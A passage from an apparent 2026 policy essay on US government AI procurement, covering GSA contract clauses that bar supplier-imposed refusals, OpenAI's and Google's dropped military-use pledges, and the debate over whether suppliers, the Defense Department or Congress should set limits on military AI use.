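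Under the licence, a supplier that objected to a use could not have withdrawn permission until the contract ended. Another sentence provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that this would have affected guardrails that are applied while the model is running and go beyond what the law requires.

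The draft stated that its ban on refusals did not require a contractor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier could therefore have lost its filters and still sold a model trained to decline certain requests. The exemption may have been included because retraining a large model for one customer is expensive, but it would have made training the most durable of the supplier's controls.

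A less noticed provision would have weakened monitoring by requiring contractors to follow "eyes off" procedures, under which their staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Agencies have good reason to want this, because their prompts may contain tax records or medical files. But it would also have made it difficult for a supplier to discover that an agency was using its model for surveillance.

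After companies objected, GSA narrowed the licence. The 17 June redraft kept the word "irrevocable" but limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the removal of the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" as a significant protection for contractors. That protection is significant, but an agency that wants broad rights can write a broad scope of work.

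GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier that keeps its limits in a usage policy on its website can therefore lose any that conflict with the clause, so it would do better to negotiate its limits into the order.

Will reports that the government may now suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. Suppliers also have seven days to report any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Here the government's interest coincides with the supplier's safeguards, because an agency may not want its model's guardrails weakened without warning.

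The civilian clause does not govern the Department's own agreements for classified networks, but its history is useful evidence about bargaining power. Many companies objecting together got the government to drop "any lawful" use from the clause within about three months. Anthropic, negotiating alone over military work, lost its place on classified systems.

### Suppliers change their policies too

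A limit the supplier controls lasts only as long as the supplier stays committed to it. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" applications by name until 10 January 2024, when the company replaced them with a shorter text that left out those words. The new version still prohibited using its services to harm people or to develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy and mentioned national security work it supported, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency. In June 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

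Google's reversal was larger. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons meant to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its replacement principles, it promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security.

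Google's list had lasted about six years and eight months, roughly twice the median lifetime of the American rules on strikes, landmines and cluster munitions. One company's pledge is not enough to show that suppliers are steadier than governments. Like the Department's 2008 rule on cluster munitions, Google's pledge lasted while the business it ruled out was small and was dropped when that business became attractive. Less than 15 months after dropping the list, Google agreed to classified work under "any lawful government purpose".

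Neither change required the consent of a customer, a legislature or the people the limits protected. Employees and users could object, as Google's staff did successfully in 2018, but company leaders could overrule them. A supplier that wants others to trust its limits therefore has the same problem as the Department has with its directive, which is that it can change them on its own. It could write the limits into a contract so that dropping them would require the customer's agreement, but a customer that dislikes a limit will readily agree to drop it.

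### Who should decide?

The Department's first argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president, and Congress funds the armed forces and can investigate them, but nobody outside a company chooses its chief executive. NSPM-11 therefore traces authority through an unbroken chain of command, from the democratic process to the troops who carry out a mission. If a company could decide during a war which lawful operations its software would support, it would have some military authority without being accountable for the result.

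One practical reason for this view is that commanders plan around the tools they expect to have, and a filter that blocks an unfamiliar request mid-operation could lead to deaths. CSIS goes further than the administration and argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, as it owns its nuclear arsenal, to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". CSIS still wants private companies to build the software. Michael also thought the Department had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading model can change from month to month.

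Suppliers reply that they know things about their systems the customer does not. They have seen how a model fails in training and testing, and in far more uses than a single ministry sees. Dario Amodei made mainly this kind of argument against fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping its own researchers involved. It said in February that it had waited to take on classified work until its safeguards were ready.

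This argument is strong on reliability but does not extend to everything suppliers want to forbid. A company may know better than a general how often its model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, but it has no special expertise in whether the government should be allowed to analyse Americans' purchased location data, which is a question about liberty and security. Even on reliability, the supplier's knowledge is incomplete, because it seldom sees classified sensor data or the conditions in which troops will use the model. The Department, in turn, can't fully judge a model if its maker withholds how it was built. Each side needs information from the other, which supports joint testing before deployment more than it supports letting either side decide alone.

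The democratic argument also proves less than the Department wants, because it supports elected government as a whole and the Department is only one part of that. Nguyen thinks the standoff with Anthropic did not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and he would give the task to Congress. A supplier could consistently accept a vote by Congress to impose a limit, or to have none, and still refuse to accept whatever the Secretary currently thinks is lawful.

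A supplier can do much more harm by objecting after troops have come to depend on its system than by stating its limits before the sale. When the limits are stated in advance, the government can buy something else, and commanders know what they are getting. The supplier is then refusing a sale, as businesses often do, rather than vetoing an operation. The Department has good reason to guard against later objections, and Section 2(c) is aimed at them, but "any lawful use" also rules out limits stated before the sale.

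When one model is far better than the rest, the government has no real alternative, so a limit agreed before the sale works much like a veto. The Department says it is no longer in that position. If so, a single company's refusal no longer endangers its operations, and the practical case for forbidding suppliers to set limits is weaker than it was in February. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.
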